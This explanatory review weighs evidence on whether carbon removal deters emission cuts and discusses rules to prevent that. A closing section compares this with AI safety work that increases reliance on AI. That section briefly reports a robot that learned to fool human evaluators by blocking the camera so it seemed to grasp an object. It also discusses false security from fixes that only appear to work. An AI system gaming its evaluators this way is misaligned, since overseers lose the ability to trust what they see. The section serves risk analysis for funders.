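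The newsletter result is hard to interpret. In the last row, the group invited people to support work on removal, so a low sign-up rate could simply mean that environmentalists dislike removal. The middle row is better evidence because people were asked to help cut emissions, as in the plain message. But that advertisement was longer and more complicated than the plain one, which alone may have put people off. Merk and Wagner add that clicks on Facebook are mostly evidence about behaviour on Facebook.

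Many of the other experiments test solar geoengineering, and several found the opposite of deterrence. Merk and Wagner cite a 2016 German study in which about 650 people could spend their own money on carbon offsets. Those who had learned about solar geoengineering did not spend less, and if anything spent more, possibly because the idea frightened them. In a 2021 survey, reading about solar geoengineering increased Americans' support for a carbon tax. Raimi and colleagues (2019), however, found that descriptions of geoengineering could reduce support for emission cuts, and that the size of the effect depended on the description.

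*Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (2024) describes one of the more careful tests, with a representative sample of 2,284 Americans and an analysis plan published in advance. The test measured donations to climate charities and clicks on petitions as well as opinions, and found that learning about solar geoengineering had no significant effect. These results do not transfer directly to carbon removal. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere alarms people, which can increase their support for cutting emissions, whereas a removal method such as planting trees alarms hardly anyone.

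Recent work has looked more at what people think of removal itself. *Learning increases both acceptability and scrutiny of carbon dioxide removal methods* (Dörpmund, Reiner and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people before and after a six-week online course. Participants became both more accepting and more critical of removal, but the researchers could match before-and-after answers for only 29 people, all of whom had chosen to take the course. *Removing carbon, governing deployment* (Scott-Buechler, 2026) surveyed 1,488 American adults and asked about deterrence directly. Respondents tended to expect that a law supporting removal would increase the use of renewable energy. They could be wrong, but their answers suggest that most Americans don't yet think of removal as an alternative to wind and solar power.

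These experiments all measure how people respond to a short text or a course. People who hear for twenty years that machines will remove carbon dioxide from the air may respond differently, but by then researchers will have no comparison group, because everyone will have heard the claim.

### A game in which policymakers expect citizens to relax

A politician may hold back a technology for fear that voters would do less themselves, even if they wouldn't. Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022), in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, tested this online with groups of five. Four "citizens" started with 100 tokens each, worth a cent apiece. They would lose their remaining tokens in a simulated climate disaster unless they paid a total of 160, or 40 each, to prevent it. The fifth player, the "policymaker", could not pay but could use geoengineering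 for free. Geoengineering had a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% chance of preventing the disaster, and did no harm if it failed. Only the policymaker knew the chance. The citizens learned whether the policymaker had used geoengineering, and then decided how much to pay.

Citizens paid about the same either way. In a second experiment, some citizens didn't know the range of possible chances, and they still paid about 50 tokens on average. Policymakers expected citizens to pay less. 99% of policymakers used geoengineering when it had a 90% chance of success, but only 39% did when the chance was 10%, although using it could only help.

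Citizens would keep fewer tokens on average if they all relied on geoengineering than if they all paid. A citizen who paid 40 tokens kept 60 for certain if the others paid too. If everyone relied on geoengineering at an average chance of 50%, each would keep 100 tokens half the time, or 50 on average. The game therefore tested whether a fix makes people foolishly optimistic, but not what they do when paying less looks sensible, as it does in the climate models when future removal is cheap.

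The policymakers' caution also harmed their groups less than it might seem. On average, citizens were contributing more than the 40 tokens needed, so many groups would have escaped the disaster anyway. Still, this is the only experiment here in which a player acting as a government made the decision, and the policymakers' mistake was to fear deterrence too much.

### Nine workshops on how deterrence could happen

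For *Attractions of delay*, McLaren, Willis and colleagues (2021) held nine workshops in 2018 and 2019, five in London and four online, to find out how deterrence might come about in politics and business. The 66 participants included 21 academics, 15 people from industry or consultancy, 11 from campaign groups or unions, ten students, five people from policy-making bodies and four from the media.

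Each group worked through an imagined history of carbon removal in which promises were made in 2020, results were disappointing in 2030, and by 2050 the promises had held back emission cuts. The researchers varied the removal method and the politics. In one story, governments everywhere adopt credits for storing carbon in soil. Fraud spreads, farmers use the gains to keep more livestock, and the soil releases carbon as it warms. In another, authoritarian governments in China and the United States compete to build air capture, and American companies turn the captured CO2 into fuel instead of storing it.

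Most participants found deterrence plausible. They expected owners of fossil fuel assets to look for loopholes, promoters to quote the lowest possible cost, and industries such as aviation to declare their own emissions too hard to cut. They thought exaggerated promises were most likely for cheap methods whose results are difficult to check, such as soil carbon. For expensive machines, they worried more that companies would use the captured CO2 to extract oil or make fuel.

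Some sceptics in the groups argued that the world needs both removal and emission cuts and would therefore do both. Others thought removal too expensive or too small to displace anything. Still others expected somebody to notice the failure and step in, since, as one group put it, "bullshit has a half-life". McLaren and colleagues answer that a promise can replace action even when the technology behind it is small and expensive. The record of carbon capture at coal plants suggests they are right, but their answer doesn't show how often this happens.

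The workshops are a better guide to how deterrence could work than to how common it is. McLaren and colleagues wrote deterrence into every scenario, so it is unsurprising that participants discussed it and often came to accept it. The researchers asked themselves whether they were "witch-hunting", or treating a denial of deterrence as a symptom of it, and decided that they were not accusing anyone personally. But they argue that the objections raised in the workshops are "an indicator of the prevalence of the problem". On that reasoning, agreement and disagreement both count as evidence of deterrence, so no workshop could have counted against it.

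*Carbon removal experts* (Hiar, 2024) reports on a large survey in which carbon removal researchers said that removal could discourage efforts to prevent emissions. The researchers have some reason to play down this risk, which makes their view more credible, but it is still a forecast.

### What companies plan and do

Some oil executives have said openly that they hope carbon removal will help keep their industry going. In March 2023 Vicki Hollub, the chief executive of Occidental Petroleum, told an energy conference in Houston that direct air capture would be "the technology that helps to preserve our industry over time". She said it gave the industry a licence to operate for several more decades. That summer Occidental agreed to buy the air capture company Carbon Engineering for $1.1 billion.

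That statement is direct evidence of motive, but much weaker evidence that air capture has increased oil production. A few months later Occidental agreed to buy CrownRock, a shale oil producer, for about $12 billion. A company that spends ten times as much on oil fields as on air capture would probably have kept producing oil without air capture. Air capture may matter more for whether governments and investors let the company keep producing oil, and that effect could take decades to appear.

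In 2021 Shell planned to use credits from forests and other natural projects to offset about 120 million tonnes of CO2 a year by 2030 from the fuels it sells. It abandoned that goal in 2023. The following year it loosened its 2030 target for the carbon intensity of its products and dropped the one for 2035. Shell did not replace the planned credits with additional cuts, and McLaren's estimate is based on the same failure happening globally. But high oil and gas prices had made Shell's main business more attractive, which could explain why it both dropped the credits and weakened its targets. Many of the credits would also have come from protecting existing forests, which avoids emissions but removes little CO2.

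Microsoft is the largest buyer of engineered carbon removal and has promised that by 2030 it will remove more CO2 than it emits. Its emissions were about 23% higher in its 2024 financial year than in 2020. This growth came largely from building and supplying data centres, and emissions have grown in the same way at other technology companies that buy far less removal, so the increase is not clear evidence of deterrence.

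To get past single cases like these, Niklas Stolz and Benedict Probst compared 89 multinational companies, including oil companies, carmakers and airlines, in *The negligible role of carbon offsetting in corporate climate strategies* (2025). They found no significant difference in past emission cuts or climate targets between companies that used offsets and those that did not. Companies choose whether to buy offsets, and one that cares about the climate may both buy them and cut emissions, which could hide some deterrence. Most offsets also pay for avoided emissions instead of removal. Even so, if companies had a strong tendency to buy credits instead of cutting emissions, some difference should have appeared.

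Case studies can detect effects that comparing emissions would miss. Markusson and colleagues describe research on petrochemical companies that present air capture as a future source of carbon for making plastic. If the carbon will eventually come from the air, the companies don't have to explain how they will make less plastic or use less oil. In forestry, one study found that better measurement let owners sell more credits without storing any more carbon. For example, a forest might store 100 tonnes, with cautious rules allowing its owner to sell credits for 80. If better sensors raise that to 95, buyers can justify another 15 tonnes of emissions even though the forest still stores 100.

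The wording of company statements is easier to study than their effect. *Beyond ‘doing both’* sorts recent statements by how clearly they put emission cuts first. Carbonfuture, which runs a marketplace for removal, is at the vague end. It compares the atmosphere to a bath that needs the tap turned off and the plug pulled. The insurer AXA puts cutting emissions "first and foremost" but doesn't explain what that requires. Vague statements leave companies room to delay cuts. But in the survey experiments, even very different descriptions of removal barely changed people's views, so better wording alone may not achieve much.

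### How national plans rely on removal

The long-term climate strategies that governments publish under the Paris Agreement show how much they expect to still emit at net zero, known as residual emissions. Holly Jean Buck and colleagues examined these strategies in their paper *Why residual emissions matter right now* (2023). Among the rich countries that gave figures, expected residual emissions averaged 18% of current emissions. Most strategies did not say precisely which sectors these would come from, and few explained how carbon removal would balance them.

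A year later Harry Smith and colleagues analysed 71 strategies and found that only 26 quantified residual emissions. Among the rich countries, these averaged 21% of peak emissions and ranged from 5% to 52%. Rich countries can buy the same heat pumps and electric cars, so technology alone cannot explain a tenfold difference. Farming explains some of it, because nobody knows how to raise cattle without methane, and some probably reflects what each government was willing to ask of its industries and voters.

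A high figure for residual emissions does not prove deterrence, because a government without the option of removal might have kept the emissions and dropped its net-zero target. A plan for 2050 also doesn't directly determine what a country cuts this decade, so researchers have to look at particular decisions to learn about those cuts.

In its 2022 aviation strategy, for example, the British government expected passenger numbers to grow by about 70% between 2018 and 2050 and chose not to limit them directly. It projected that even with cleaner fuels and better aircraft, aviation would still emit about 19 million tonnes of CO2 in 2050, which carbon removal would have to balance. Its official climate advisers had recommended limiting the growth in flights, but removal let the government reject that advice and still describe the plan as compatible with net zero. Without it, ministers who wanted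 to keep flights affordable might well have rejected the advice anyway, but they would have had to admit that the plan conflicted with the target.

European Union law explicitly lets member states count carbon stored in forests and soils against emissions from transport and other sectors, according to research that Markusson and colleagues discuss. The law caps this at 262 million tonnes over the 2020s, a little over 1% of what those sectors emit in a decade. This is unusually clear evidence that a government can cut less because of removal, though it also suggests that the amount is so far small.

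Officials rarely discuss the risk in detail. Markusson and colleagues also cover interviews in Switzerland, where policymakers knew the category of residual emissions was flexible but said little about it. They tended to answer concerns about deterrence by saying that the country needs all the options. The case studies are all European, a gap their editors acknowledge, and they leave out the large oil exporters, where the incentive to promise removal is probably strongest.

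### The dispute over what counts as evidence

Carton and colleagues reviewed research on mitigation deterrence in 2023 to find out why its conclusions differ so much. They found wide agreement that deterrence occurs in modelled pathways. Researchers disagree about the real world, and their conclusions vary with their methods. Those who study individuals mostly find little deterrence, while those who study industries and institutions find a good deal.

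Carton and colleagues side with the second group, because experiments on individuals leave out the political and economic setting. The criticism is fair, because no survey of voters could have uncovered Hollub's reasons for liking air capture. Markusson and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, go further, arguing that deterrence is too closely connected to everything else to isolate as a single piece of evidence.

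However, a case study of an industry with a motive to delay will nearly always find people using removal to defend what they already do, even if removal changed nothing. Checking particular decisions is more useful, as it is with promises of carbon capture. Cabinet papers showing that ministers dropped a planned measure because of removal would be strong evidence of deterrence, and papers showing that they had already dropped it for other reasons would count against it.

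Sceptics say that delay in cutting emissions has many other causes. One workshop participant called the effect of removal "a negligible rounding error" compared with populism and economic upheaval. This view has some historical support, since the world's fossil CO2 emissions rose by more than half between 1990 and 2014, when few governments had any plan for removal. McLaren and Markusson would reply that other promised technologies, such as carbon capture, delayed cuts in those years. That may be right, but it also implies that without removal governments would have found another excuse, and that removal itself adds little to the delay.

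Another objection is that the fear of deterrence itself does harm. *Green moral hazards* (Wagner and Zizzamia, 2022) argues that dismissing a technology on these grounds is often unproductive. It proposes that opponents use the alarm over geoengineering to draw attention to the underlying problem, as happened by accident in some of the experiments. C2G's *Carbon Removal* reports that workshop participants feared policymakers would throw "the baby out with the bath water" and stop supporting removal that the world will need. McLaren and colleagues also cite surveys in Britain and the United States in which worries about deterrence reduced public support for removal.

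The objection that fear of deterrence has stopped removal projects is as hard to prove as the claim that removal projects have stopped emission cuts, because outside the laboratory it is hard to know what would have happened otherwise. Removal is tiny compared with what climate plans require, but high costs and a lack of buyers are enough to explain that. The US Congress set aside $3.5 billion for air capture hubs in 2021, in the middle of the debate about deterrence.

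### How strong the evidence is for each group

The evidence is fairly good that hearing about carbon removal once has little or no effect on individuals' support for emission cuts. The exceptions, such as the newsletter sign-ups, are inconsistent and mostly have other possible explanations. The claim that removal doesn't deter individuals from supporting cuts is therefore well supported, but only for short exposure and mainly for Americans.

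There is strong evidence that some companies want carbon removal to prolong the use of fossil fuels, but only weak evidence that it has made companies emit more. The comparison of 89 companies suggests that any average effect of offsets is modest. The effect could still be large in the few oil and petrochemical companies that have most to gain, which an average across industries would not show.

Governments matter most because they set the rules that companies and households follow, but they are the hardest to study. Many plan to rely on carbon removal, and the European rule and the British aviation strategy show how it can replace emissions cuts. This reliance has probably led governments to cut less in particular decisions, but the total effect is unknown because researchers have not been able to determine how many of the cuts would otherwise have gone ahead.

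## Rules meant to stop carbon removal and capture from displacing emission cuts

Rules can make it harder for governments to substitute planned carbon removal for emission cuts. In 2019 Duncan McLaren and several colleagues proposed that governments and companies set separate targets for cutting emissions and removing carbon, and track progress on each separately. They had interviewed or held workshops with 80 people in nine countries, and every workshop group suggested or broadly supported separating the two.

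At a UN environment meeting in Nairobi in March 2019, the American and Saudi delegations objected to wording against using geoengineering as a substitute for faster emission cuts. They argued that carbon removal should be an alternative to cuts.

### How separate targets work

The World Resources Institute, a research organisation in Washington, gives the example of a country that emitted 500 million tonnes (Mt) of CO2 in 2015 and wants to lower net emissions by 95%, to 25 Mt, by 2050. It could cut emissions by 90% and remove 25 Mt a year (plan A in the table). Plan B, added here for comparison, relies more on removal.

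| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2050 | 50 Mt | 150 Mt |
| Planned removal | 25 Mt | 125 Mt |
| Net emissions if the plan works | 25 Mt | 25 Mt |
| Net emissions if a fifth of the removal works | 45 Mt | 125 Mt |
| Meets a single net target of 25 Mt? | Yes | Yes |
| Meets separate targets (emit at most 50 Mt, remove at least 25 Mt)? | Yes | No |

Under the single target, the government can switch from plan A to plan B without breaking any promise. Separate targets also matter when removal goes better than expected. If the country removes an extra 20 Mt, a single target allows it to emit 20 Mt more. With separate targets, it still has to keep emissions to 50 Mt, so its net emissions fall to 5 Mt.

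A government can evade the rule by setting a weak target for cuts, for example by adopting plan B's 150 Mt and 125 Mt as its two targets. Voters and opposition parties would at least see how much removal it was counting on, and could ask why.

Having two targets also makes counting harder, because a BECCS plant both emits and removes CO2, and officials could count the same tonne towards both targets. McLaren and colleagues acknowledged this problem but thought the benefits far outweighed it.

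They also wanted to apply the separation to individual industries. A farming industry with a single net-zero goal could store carbon in its soils and keep producing as much beef as before. If it had to cut emissions first, and the government encouraged people to eat less meat, it would emit less and free land for other uses, including carbon removal.

### The cost of separate targets

Many economists would object that separate targets make climate policy more expensive. Suppose plan A's additional 100 Mt of cuts cost $300 a tonne on average, while removal costs $200. Plan A then costs $10 billion a year more than plan B for the same planned net emissions. Total cost is lowest when the last tonne cut costs the same as the last tonne removed, and a government that fixes both amounts decades ahead would achieve this only by luck.

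Some supporters of separate targets accept part of this. Höglund, Mitchell-Larson and Delerce (2023), in *How to avoid carbon removal delaying emissions reductions*, recommend fixed, separate targets for the short and medium term. They advise against fixing the mid-century proportions of cuts and removal now, because nobody knows how their costs will develop.

One reply to the economists is that the saving depends on the removal happening. If each tonne does $500 of damage, as in the earlier factory example, a 20% chance that the removal fails would cancel the saving.

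Another reply concerns how long the carbon stays stored. Suppose a forest credit costs $30 and the trees hold the carbon for 40 years. CO2 from fossil fuels affects the climate for thousands of years, so somebody has to buy a new credit every 40 years. At a constant price and a 3% discount rate, the present value of all these purchases is about $43, which is less than many emission cuts cost. But this only works if people keep buying credits in 2066, 2106 and every 40 years after that.

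Even permanent removal can prolong dependence on fossil fuels. Höglund and colleagues calculate that at $200 a tonne, offsetting a litre of petrol would cost about 50 cents, or a quarter of the pump price in many European countries. Many drivers might pay this and keep their petrol cars, which would slow the switch to electric ones. One driver who pays for real, permanent removal does the climate no harm, but if removal is scarce, millions of drivers doing so would use up the supply that aircraft and cement works need.

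### Limits on how much removal may offset

A simpler rule limits how much removal a plan may count on. The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate plans, requires companies to cut emissions by at least 90% and allows removal only for the rest. If removal replaces cuts and then fails, the failure would affect at most a tenth of the original emissions.

A company can weaken the limit on offsetting by choosing a base year when its emissions were high. If it emitted 10 Mt in 2019 and 6 Mt in 2024, a 10% limit lets it offset 1 Mt a year with 2019 as the base year, but only 0.6 Mt with 2024. The company can also sell its dirtiest plants to a company that has no target.

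Governments can also set criteria for which emissions count as residual. Höglund and colleagues would compare the cost, availability and side effects of removal with those of further cuts, including cuts made by consuming less. *Beyond ‘doing both’* proposes a stricter test: residual emissions should come only from essential activities, not from ones that are merely expensive or politically difficult to change.

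Such criteria are meant to stop industries from declaring their emissions too hard to cut and offsetting them instead. But the World Resources Institute points out that there is no consistent definition of residual emissions, so an airline has an incentive to lobby for its emissions to be classed as residual. Regulators could grant that status for a few years at a time and review it as alternatives get cheaper.

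The "like-for-like" rule matches the type of storage to the source of the carbon. A company may offset CO2 from fossil fuels only with storage that lasts about as long as the fuel would have stayed underground, while tree planting can offset emissions from cleared land. It guards against storage that fails and cheap credits that make people feel entitled to emit. A company could evade the rule by getting short-lived storage certified as permanent.

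Höglund and colleagues add that, because permanent removal is so expensive, the rule discourages companies from using it to avoid cuts. This effect will weaken if removal becomes cheap, which supporters of removal are trying to achieve.

### Rules for capture plants and fuel producers

In 2023 the environmental groups Bellona and E3G published a "ladder" that ranks European uses of carbon capture. Uses rank higher if capture does a lot for the climate and few alternatives exist, so cement and lime works rank well above coal power stations. A government that funded only the highest-ranked uses would avoid much of the lock-in that critics fear.

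The ranking has no legal force, and even if it did, developers could get around it by connecting a cement works and a gas power station to the same pipeline and presenting the whole cluster as an industrial project. The ranking also needs regular revision as alternatives improve.

Minimum capture rates address plants that capture only part of their emissions. The US Environmental Protection Agency adopted such a rule in 2024. It would have required coal plants that planned to run beyond 2038 to cut their emissions, starting in 2032, by as much as 90% capture would. Plants that committed to closing before 2032 were exempt, so owners would have had to choose between cutting a plant's emissions and closing it. The Trump administration proposed repealing the rule in 2025.

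Measured capture rates at existing plants show that owners can evade a minimum capture rate by treating only part of the exhaust and reporting the rate for that part. They can also ask for more time once the plant is running. A stricter rule would cover the whole site from its first day and require the plant to stop running when capture fails, but it would still not cover methane leaks from the gas supply.

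A carbon takeback obligation applies to the companies that sell fossil fuels rather than those that burn them. Producers and importers would have to store a share of the CO2 from their products, rising to 100% by the date set for net zero. If a barrel of oil produces 0.5 tonnes of CO2, and capturing and storing a tonne costs $150, the obligation adds $7.50 to the cost of a barrel at a 10% share and $75 at 100%.

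An obligation to store CO2 addresses promised capture that never arrives, because a producer could not sell oil by merely planning to store the CO2 later. Höglund and colleagues suggest it for cases where people disagree about which uses of fossil fuels are justified. Under a full obligation, anyone could burn oil for any purpose, provided somebody stored the same amount of CO2.

A producer could try to count CO2 it already separates from natural gas, or CO2 it injects to recover more oil. The larger danger is that the industry persuades a government to stop raising the share. If the share stayed at 10% permanently, oil companies could advertise their storage sites while 90% of the CO2 from their products still went into the air.

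The nearest existing law is the EU's Net-Zero Industry Act of 2024. It requires oil and gas producers to develop sites that can store 50 Mt of CO2 a year by 2030, and each company's share depends on how much it produced. The law doesn't require the producers to store any CO2 in those sites.

### Targets in the EU, Sweden and the UK

Few governments have a separate target for removal, but several have set a minimum for emission cuts within a net-zero goal. The World Resources Institute lists Sweden, California and Washington State among them.

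| Place | Main target | Minimum for emission cuts alone | Role of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 90% net cut from 1990 by 2040 | None for 2040 | Counts towards the net target |
| Sweden | Net zero by 2045 | 85% below 1990 | Can cover the rest, along with cuts paid for in other countries |
| United Kingdom | Net zero by 2050 | None in law | Counts towards the net target |
| California | Net zero by 2045 | 85% below 1990 | Expected to cover the rest |
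| Washington State | Net zero by 2050 | 95% | Expected to cover the rest |

The **European Union**'s 2021 climate law allows removals to contribute no more than 225 Mt towards the 2030 target of a 55% net cut in emissions. For 2040, the European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change went further and called for separate targets for emissions, permanent removal and temporary removal. This was its first recommendation, according to Carbon Market Watch's *EU scientific body’s call for separate binding climate targets* (2025).

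The EU did not follow this advice. The law it adopted in March 2026 requires a 90% net cut in emissions by 2040, with 85% achieved inside the EU and up to 5% from international credits (European Commission, *2040 climate target*). The 85% excludes those credits but still combines emission cuts with removals. In May 2026, campaigners were still asking for a separate target for permanent removal (Carbon Market Watch, *Position paper on removals in the post 2030 target climate architecture*, 2026).

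The dispute has since moved to the EU's Emissions Trading System, in which power stations, factories and airlines must hand in one allowance for each tonne they emit. A cap limits the total number of allowances and falls every year. Carbon Gap's *Legislative proposal on carbon removals in the EU Emissions Trading System* (2026) distinguishes two ways to add removal to this market. Removal added "below" the cap doesn't let companies emit more, so net emissions fall. Removal added "above" the cap lets them emit another tonne for each tonne removed, so net emissions stay the same.

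In July 2026 the European Commission proposed the second way. Its *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) says that 250 Mt of permanent removal will give industry "more breathing space". ICAP, a forum for governments that run carbon markets, reports that the Commission would auction 250 million additional allowances between 2031 and 2040 and spend the money on BECCS and air capture.

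Carbon Gap, which campaigns for more removal, welcomes the purchases but warns that the proposal doesn't guarantee 250 Mt of removal. The Commission would have another 10 million allowances to cover the price difference between an allowance and a tonne of removal. If allowances sell for €100 and removal costs €200 a tonne, all 260 million allowances would pay for only 130 Mt. Companies could emit 250 Mt more, so net emissions would rise by 120 Mt. The allowances alone would pay for the full 250 Mt only if removal cost at most 4% more than an allowance.

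The proposal would also return to the general pool any of these allowances that the Commission did not auction for removal. Companies could then use them to emit up to 250 Mt with no removal to balance it. The Commission included a safeguard for international credits. ICAP reports that the cap would fall faster from 2036 if good credits were unavailable. Carbon Gap wants a similar safeguard for removal.

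The risk of a shortfall is considerable. *What the EU ETS proposal means for carbon removal* (Grey, 2026), published by a company that certifies removal credits, reports that the durable removal industry has delivered just over 1.6 Mt so far. Grey still calls the plan serious and credible. Brazzola, Tenkhoff and Sultani (2026), in *Die Integration der CO2-Entnahme in den Emissionshandel der EU*, criticise it for giving too little incentive to scale up the technology.

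The Commission also wants the emissions cap to fall more slowly after 2030, because at the present rate it would reach zero around 2040. Carbon Brief reports that WWF and other analysts estimate the whole proposal would add about 2 billion tonnes of emissions, eight times the amount linked to removal. The EU could therefore reject the removal plan and still cut emissions far more slowly than the present rules require. The proposal is not yet law. Ministers were discussing it in October, and Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) describes a leaked compromise in November that aims to protect industry from rising carbon costs.

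If carbon removal had a separate market, removals could not replace emission allowances, so a company that bought more removal would still need just as many allowances for its own emissions. In 2019, McLaren and colleagues suggested considering such a market. Rathke (2026), in *EU-Emissionshandel*, presents a proposal by Nils Meyer-Ohlendorf of the Ecologic Institute, a German think tank, to give companies a duty to remove CO2 that is independent of their duty to cut emissions.

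**Sweden** comes closer to separate targets. It requires emission cuts of at least 85%, which leaves 15% for other measures. The state also pays for removal directly, and in 2025 it awarded a subsidy of about 20 billion kronor to a BECCS plant in Stockholm. The plant's owner has also sold removal credits to Microsoft, so the country and the company could both claim the same tonne unless the rules prevent it. The government could also meet part of the 15% by paying for cuts abroad, which would reduce the removal Sweden needs without requiring more cuts at home.

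The **United Kingdom** has a single net target in law, although the government said in 2021 that it wanted at least 5 Mt of engineered removal a year by 2030. Its rules for admitting removals to its carbon market are stricter than the EU proposal. In 2025 the British authorities decided to admit engineered removal, probably from the end of the decade, without raising the total number of allowances at first, so each allowance issued for a removal would replace one that an emitter could otherwise have bought. Britain and the EU plan to link their markets, which could reopen the question.

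The difference between the British and EU plans matters for the economists' argument. Down To Earth's *EU carbon market could drive next phase of climate action* reports on a study that found the EU market could support up to 60 Mt of removal a year by 2050, and that a cap could keep this removal from slowing emission cuts. A cap prevents that slowing only if the government holds it steady or lowers it as removal enters the market.

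### Whether "doing both" is enough

Many supporters of carbon removal answer the worry about deterrence by saying the world needs both removal and emission cuts. *Beyond ‘doing both’*, by Markusson and colleagues, argues that this answer is empty unless they say how much each should contribute. The paper argues that removal should have a relatively minor role on the way to net zero, and that governments should specify which emissions may remain, from which industries and until when. It quotes as a good example a Club of Rome statement that unabated coal must end by 2050, while oil and unabated gas fall by 60–90%.

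The article also says people who write about removal should name the companies and countries that have obstructed emission cuts, starting with the largest oil and gas companies and the richest oil states. On this view, a removal target does little to prevent deterrence if those producers can keep selling as much fuel as before. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't test whether clearer language or stricter rules change what governments do. It acknowledges that wording alone cannot prevent deterrence, and calls for regulation, public planning and separate targets.

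Höglund and colleagues reply that fear of deterrence can lead to "removal deterrence", in which critics hold back removal while emission cuts keep missing their targets. Building up to 1.5 billion tonnes of removal a year would mean opening one plant every week for 28 years, with each plant removing a million tonnes a year. A government that waits until it has made all the cheap cuts would therefore start decades too late.

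These positions are closer than they sound, since both sides want separate targets and some removal now. They differ more over whether governments must also plan the decline of fossil fuels, or whether limits on emissions are enough. Limits on a country's own emissions leave out the emissions from burning its exported oil abroad. Suppose a country exports a billion barrels a year, and each causes 0.1 tonnes of CO2 during production and 0.4 tonnes when burned abroad. If the country captures 80% of its production emissions and doubles its exports, its own emissions fall from 100 Mt to 40 Mt. Emissions from burning the oil rise from 400 Mt to 800 Mt, although some of the additional oil would displace oil from elsewhere.

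Höglund and colleagues would close this gap by making countries set targets that include the emissions from their fuel exports. Strict targets in the buying countries could close it too if nearly all buyers had them and met them, because exporters would then find fewer customers. Until that happens, an exporting country can meet its own target for emission cuts while it expands oil production.

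## Arguments that AI safety fixes can increase reliance on AI

Some writers on artificial intelligence make an argument with the same structure as the case against carbon capture. They argue that making an AI system safer also makes companies more willing to deploy it and people more willing to depend on it, so total harm could rise.

An AI safety fix here means training, a filter or a test that a developer applies to a system before deploying it. The training might be RLHF, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. A filter might block requests for help building weapons, and a test might check for dangerous abilities. Structural change would mean doing without the system, delaying it or using it for fewer things.

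### Who compares AI safety with fossil fuels

Few of these writers mention carbon. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* treats AI risk and climate change as similar problems, but it likens alignment (technical work to make AI systems behave as their developers intend) to better solar panels. It also rejects the view that small wins take away the pressure for larger change, because it finds no sign of this in the history of climate policy. *Beware safety-washing* compares AI companies that exaggerate their concern for safety with companies that greenwash their products. People have also compared safety jobs at AI companies with jobs at oil companies in online debates, but those debates are mostly about careers.

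The more developed arguments use other examples and resemble the case against carbon capture only in form. *AI Safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) uses a rock climber, and *Notes on risk compensation*, by the economist Philip Trammell (2024), uses aeroplanes and racing drivers. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) discusses nuclear weapons and military AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) discusses how economies, cultures and governments depend on people.

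### Four ways alignment work could increase risk

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) advises governments and charities that want to fund alignment work. It describes four ways such work could do more harm than good, roughly in order of expected harm.

| Problem | How alignment work could increase risk | Some of their remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Relative progress | It speeds up more powerful AI by more than it improves the safeguards | Fund work that mainly reduces risk; share some findings only with safety researchers |
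| False sense of security | People think AI is safer than it is | Have outsiders audit systems; keep the ability to withdraw them |
| Dangerous valley | A system becomes safe enough for its developer to deploy, but not for society | License risky systems; limit how many organisations can deploy them |
| Bad principal | A system becomes more obedient to somebody who wants to do harm | Keep powerful systems away from such people |

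The relative progress problem arises because the same technique often makes a system both safer and more useful. Customers then pay more for the system, and the developer can spend the money on a more powerful successor. Alignment research can also produce ideas that help build more capable models. Guest and colleagues cite researchers who said that studies of how models work internally had made possible their method for handling longer texts. But Guest and colleagues suspect that such unintended contributions matter little, since many people are already trying to make AI more capable.

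A fix that only appears to work can create a false sense of security. In one experiment, people judged whether a robot hand had grasped an object, and the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be grasping it. A fix can also work well on current systems but fail on later, more capable ones. Guest and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in early 2023. They think Microsoft could have prevented much of this with existing training methods, but that not doing so may have been good for the world because the erratic behavior drew attention to alignment without causing much harm.

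The Bing example comes closest to the claim that a fix removes the pressure for larger change. As a general rule, that claim would justify leaving any small harm in place as a warning. Guest and colleagues don't recommend that, but they want researchers to explain whether a technique is likely to keep working as systems become more capable.

The bad principal problem arises when a safety fix works but the AI system serves someone who uses it to do harm. A government that wants to spy on its citizens, for example, will find an AI system more useful if it reliably follows orders. Alignment also makes the system less likely to cause an accident that hurts the government itself, so the government has less reason to hold back from using it.

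Guest and colleagues still call alignment efforts "extremely valuable" and expect them to be highly beneficial if funders deal with the four problems. They favour spending public money on reducing risk, partly because companies already have good commercial reasons to make their systems more useful.

### The dangerous valley in numbers

The valley exists because a developer receives much of the benefit of deploying a system but bears only part of the harm if something goes wrong. Suppose that deployment earns the developer 10 (the unit could be billions of dollars). A disaster would do 1,000 of harm, of which the developer would bear a tenth, or 100, in lost business and lawsuits. It gains from deployment as long as

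*10 − (chance of disaster × 100) > 0*

so it deploys if the chance is below 10%. Society as a whole gains 20, including the developer's 10, but bears the full 1,000. It benefits only if the chance is below 2%.

| Chance of disaster | Developer's expected gain from deploying | Does it deploy? | Society's expected gain from deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −5 | No | −130, which society avoids |
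| 5% | +5 | Yes | −30 |
| 2% | +8 | Yes | 0 |
| 1% | +9 | Yes | +10 |

A fix that cuts the risk from 15% to 5% therefore leads the developer to deploy, with an expected loss of 30. If researchers cut the risk to 1% instead, society gains 10. If the fix only seems to work and the true risk stays at 15%, the developer deploys by mistake and the expected loss is 130.

As with carbon capture in the coal plant example, the result depends on what the developer would have done without the fix. A developer that bears only a twentieth of the harm deploys at any risk below 20%, so it would have released the system at 15% anyway. In that case, the same fix reduces society's expected loss from 130 to 30.

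Guest and colleagues propose several ways to bring the developer's threshold closer to society's. A regulator could refuse a licence to any system with a risk above 2%. They also mention a "windfall clause", under which developers give away profits above a very high level. If the clause took 8 of the developer's profit of 10, the developer would deploy only if the risk were below 2%. In this example, making the developer liable for half of the harm would have the same effect. All three remedies require someone to estimate the risk, which is much harder for an AI disaster than for a coal plant's emissions.

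The valley can affect other decisions. A regulator might approve a system, or the public might stop objecting to it, once it seems safe enough. Guest and colleagues add that very capable models may be dangerous even during training, so a fix could also lead a company to start training a model that it otherwise wouldn't have trained.

### The doomed climber

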